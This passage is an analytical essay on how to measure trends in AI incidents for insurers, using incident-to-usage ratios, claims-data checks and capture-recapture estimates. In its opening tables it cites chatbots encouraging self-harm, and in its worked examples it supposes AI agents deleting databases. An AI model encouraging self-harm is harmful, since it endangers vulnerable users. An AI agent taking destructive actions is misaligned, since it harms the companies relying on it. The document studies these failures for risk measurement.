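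Chatbots show how much the denominator can matter. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
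| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by about 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of harmful chatbot conversations increased, but that each conversation became less likely to be harmful. Their estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, which they extended to other chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and about a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too close to flat to classify.

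The same study shows why even the numerator needs careful interpretation. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but some entries described whole groups of users or chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries.

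Self-driving cars are easier to study because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the media. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

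They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as rare or rapidly expanding, first from the database and then from the state's reports. The two classifications agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06). Someone using only the database would have missed most of the changes in the collision reports.

Over four years for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage data, the number of incidents in the database stayed about the same while the number per million miles fell. They concluded that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explained the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

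### An incident-to-usage ratio for AI

Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for frontier AI as a whole. Their report includes an analysis by AIUC that compares the growth of incidents with the growth of usage from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series:

- Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database.
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation, including notices it received under EU law and its reports of child sexual abuse material.
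- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and its reports of the same kind of material.
- Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI.

The usage index averages five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens (small pieces of text) that models processed, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending has double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use. Each series with data for 2023 is set to 1 in that year.

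By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Total incidents, as measured by the incident index, had still almost quadrupled.

AIUC tested the result by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, where the incident index contained only company disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

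These tests show that the result does not depend on any one series, but 44 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it seems because the versions reuse the same few series and are not independent. Removing a series also cannot correct a bias that the others share. If journalists and companies both reported a shrinking share of failures, the ratio would fall in almost every version even if AI had become no safer.

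The choice of denominator also changes the size of the decline considerably, even when the incidents are the same. If the usage index excludes ChatGPT's weekly users, it reaches 33.58 and the ratio falls to 11% of its 2023 level. If it excludes Gemini's monthly users instead, it reaches 15.13 and the ratio falls to 25% of its 2023 level.

Comparisons between individual series vary even more:

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Ratio at the end, with the start as 100% |
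|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Companies' spending on access to models | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on access to models | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Messages to ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only the last comparison uses two figures from the same company, and it shows a much smaller decline. But it covers only one year, and OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder.

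None of these denominators is clearly right for an insurer. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks and delete two databases in one year, then carry out 2,000 tasks and delete six databases the next, when newer models use ten times as many tokens per task. Deletions per task have risen by 50%, while deletions per token have fallen by 85%. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that models that reason at length inflate token counts. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would care more about the rate per task.

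Trout and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They have only three years of data, some series lack 2023 figures, and failures inside companies are largely invisible. The incident index mixes real harms with allegations in lawsuits and with misuse that companies stopped. Media attention may inflate the count, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting has a larger effect, which would make the decline look steeper than it is. They also removed from OpenAI's 2024 data a bulk takedown of shared links that followed a policy change. It would have made up more than 80% of the moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

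They conclude that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. This is well supported for the incidents they could observe, but it is much weaker evidence that agents have become safer in the businesses insurers cover.

### Checks to run before reporting a trend

Researchers should record every change in policy wording, with its date and the policies it affects. They can then compare claims under the old wording with those under the new. In the invented example, this would show that exclusions had cut the covered share from 0.6 to 0.2, so a fall in claims would be unsurprising.

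They should also keep claims that insurers deny and companies withdraw, but count them separately. In year two of the example, policies do not cover 240 of the 300 losses. Suppose companies report 10% of these anyway and insurers label 90% of the reports as AI, because the exclusion gives them a reason to check for it. That adds about 22 denied claims to the 10 covered ones. If companies also reported 10% of the uncovered losses in year one but insurers labelled only 20% of the reports as AI, denied claims would add fewer than two to that year's count. The combined count would then rise from about 14 to about 31, which exaggerates the increase in losses as badly as the count of covered claims alone hides it.

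To estimate the share of AI claims that insurers label, reviewers can read a random sample of the files without an AI label. Suppose 48 of the 6,000 such files in year one involve AI. A sample of 500 would contain about four, from which reviewers would estimate 48 unlabelled AI claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 120. Given the 12 labelled claims, insurers could have labelled between 9% and 48% of AI claims. Reading 2,000 files and finding 16 would narrow this range to between 13% and 31%. With either sample, reviewers would still miss AI's role in claims whose files contain no sign of it.

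Another check is to compare the trend with an independent source, which requires knowing where that source gets its data. For example, the reinsurer Swiss Re publishes a chart of growing AI incidents that draws on the AI Incident Database and a database of AI lawsuits rather than insurance claims. Agreement between this chart and the AI Incident Database would therefore confirm very little.

The sources may also count different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a public collection of agent failures in which each event gets one record, however many victims it has, so one record could correspond to hundreds of claims. According to the paper, the collection's counts also depend on who publishes, with one research site supplying the largest block of records, and none of the counts is an estimate of how often agents fail.

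Claims data could also be compared with company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US securities regulators. When an incident had no matching disclosure, the researchers could not tell whether it had cost the company nothing or the company had left out the cost. Claims could help answer that question for insured losses. But the study covered only companies that file with those regulators. OpenAI did not file at the time, although it was involved in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

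Finally, researchers should report a range that reflects what they don't know about c, n and l. These are plausible ranges for the invented example:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Claims labelled AI | 12 | 10 |
| Share covered | 0.5–0.7 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Share notified | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Share labelled | 0.15–0.25 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Estimated losses | 114–400 | 160–740 |

The ranges overlap so much that a researcher could not say whether losses had risen. They are wide partly because each end is calculated as if all three shares were wrong in the same direction. A simulation that varied the shares separately would give narrower ranges. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

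Unreported cases also create uncertainty about causes. Suppose 30 of 100 reported failures happened because nobody had to approve the agent's actions. If another 100 failures went unreported, the true share could be as low as 15%, if none of them had that cause, or as high as 65%, if all of them did. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

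### Estimating the losses that two sources both missed

When two sources independently record the same kind of loss, their overlap can indicate how many losses neither recorded. Suppose insurers have 60 cases of agents deleting data in one year, hosting companies have 80, and 24 appear on both lists. The insurers have found 24 of the hosting companies' 80 cases, or 30%. If they found 30% of all cases, their 60 cases imply a total of 200:

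total = (60 × 80) / 24 = 200

The two lists contain 116 different cases, so an estimated 84 are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many of those turned up in a second catch.

Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, applied capture-recapture to an insurer's records and a national register in Sweden. In 2013 the insurer had 44,075 injuries and the register had 70,063, with 31,189 in both. The paper reports that 13,522 injuries were missing from both sources, but the standard formula gives about 16,060, or 16% of the estimated total. The higher figure fits the paper's other results better, because 15.0% to 22.6% of injuries were reported as missing in each of three groups of workers.

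The two sources missed an estimated 18% of injuries that needed no specialist or hospital care but only 3% of those that put someone in hospital. AI losses could follow a similar pattern, so researchers should make separate estimates for small and large losses. The method also assumes that both sources cover the same companies and period, define the loss the same way, and allow researchers to match cases correctly. If researchers overlooked six of the 24 matches in the deletion example, they would estimate 267 losses instead of 200.

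The hardest assumption to satisfy is independence, which means appearing on one list does not make a case more or less likely to appear on the other. Suppose there were 200 deletions, but the most damaging ones were especially likely to reach both insurers and hosting companies. The overlap might then be 40, and the formula would give only 120. If instead companies that recovered their data with the hosting company's help had no need to claim, the overlap might be only 12, and the formula would give 400. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can test independence directly.

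Dependence is especially strong when one source passes cases to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. They used records from drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England used heroin or crack cocaine. These sources were dependent because courts and police referred people to treatment. Four statistical models fitted the records perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 people.

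AI datasets could easily have the same problem. If a broker sends a case to both an insurer and a public database, researchers can't use that overlap to estimate how many cases both missed. Jones and colleagues recommend recording referrals and the date each case entered each source, so that researchers can remove cases that one source passed to another.

Researchers can also combine sources that depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC should probably count as one source too, because *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, describes all three as relying mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports.

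*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, since a third can help reveal dependence between the other two. But Jones and colleagues had three sources and still could not tell which of their estimates was right. Insurers and hosting companies are both more likely to hear about the largest AI failures, so it may be most defensible to treat an overlap estimate of AI losses as a minimum.

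### Questions that claims data can and cannot answer

Claims data can show which failures are common among the losses that insured companies report, if insurers record the causes. It can also show what those losses cost. These findings may not apply to companies without insurance or to failures whose losses are too small to claim for.

Claims are probably most useful for testing safeguards, because gaps in the data can cancel out when two groups are compared. Suppose 5,000 companies require human approval before an agent deletes anything and have six claims labelled as AI losses, while 5,000 similar companies without that rule have 18. If both groups have the same coverage, reporting and labelling, the companies with the rule have a third as many AI losses. But if they also keep better logs, so that insurers label twice as large a share of their AI claims correctly, they have a sixth as many.

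Careful companies may also be more likely to adopt safeguards, just as careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with automatic braking. Researchers can avoid some of this problem when a vendor changes a setting for everyone. For example, Railway decided to delay deletions made by software, so researchers could compare its customers' claims before and after the change. They would still need to check whether customers had started to use agents more over the same period.

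Claims data cannot measure harms that produce no insured loss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that public incident records probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report. Insurers' records would probably miss even more of them, because a claim also requires someone to connect the harm to a company and seek payment.

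Researchers also cannot use claims to count near misses that nobody reported to an insurer. Companies' logs may include these near misses, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends that researchers work with companies to obtain such records. With them, researchers could also calculate how often a failure leads to harm.

Claims data also cannot be used to estimate the risk of unprecedented catastrophes, though for a different reason. If 10,000 insured companies go a year without one, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about three per 10,000 companies a year. At that rate, a million companies using AI could still have 300 catastrophes a year, so the absence of claims is almost no reassurance. Even this weak limit applies only if next year's systems resemble this year's. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes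 that cost more than $50 billion, so claims would record little of the damage even after one happened.

Insurers can sometimes use other evidence to estimate risks for which they have few claims. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers put the risk of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated, while a government report from the same period put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. The insurers had very little loss data, so they presumably relied mostly on engineering judgement. For AI catastrophes, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers and governments develop detailed scenarios instead of waiting for claims.
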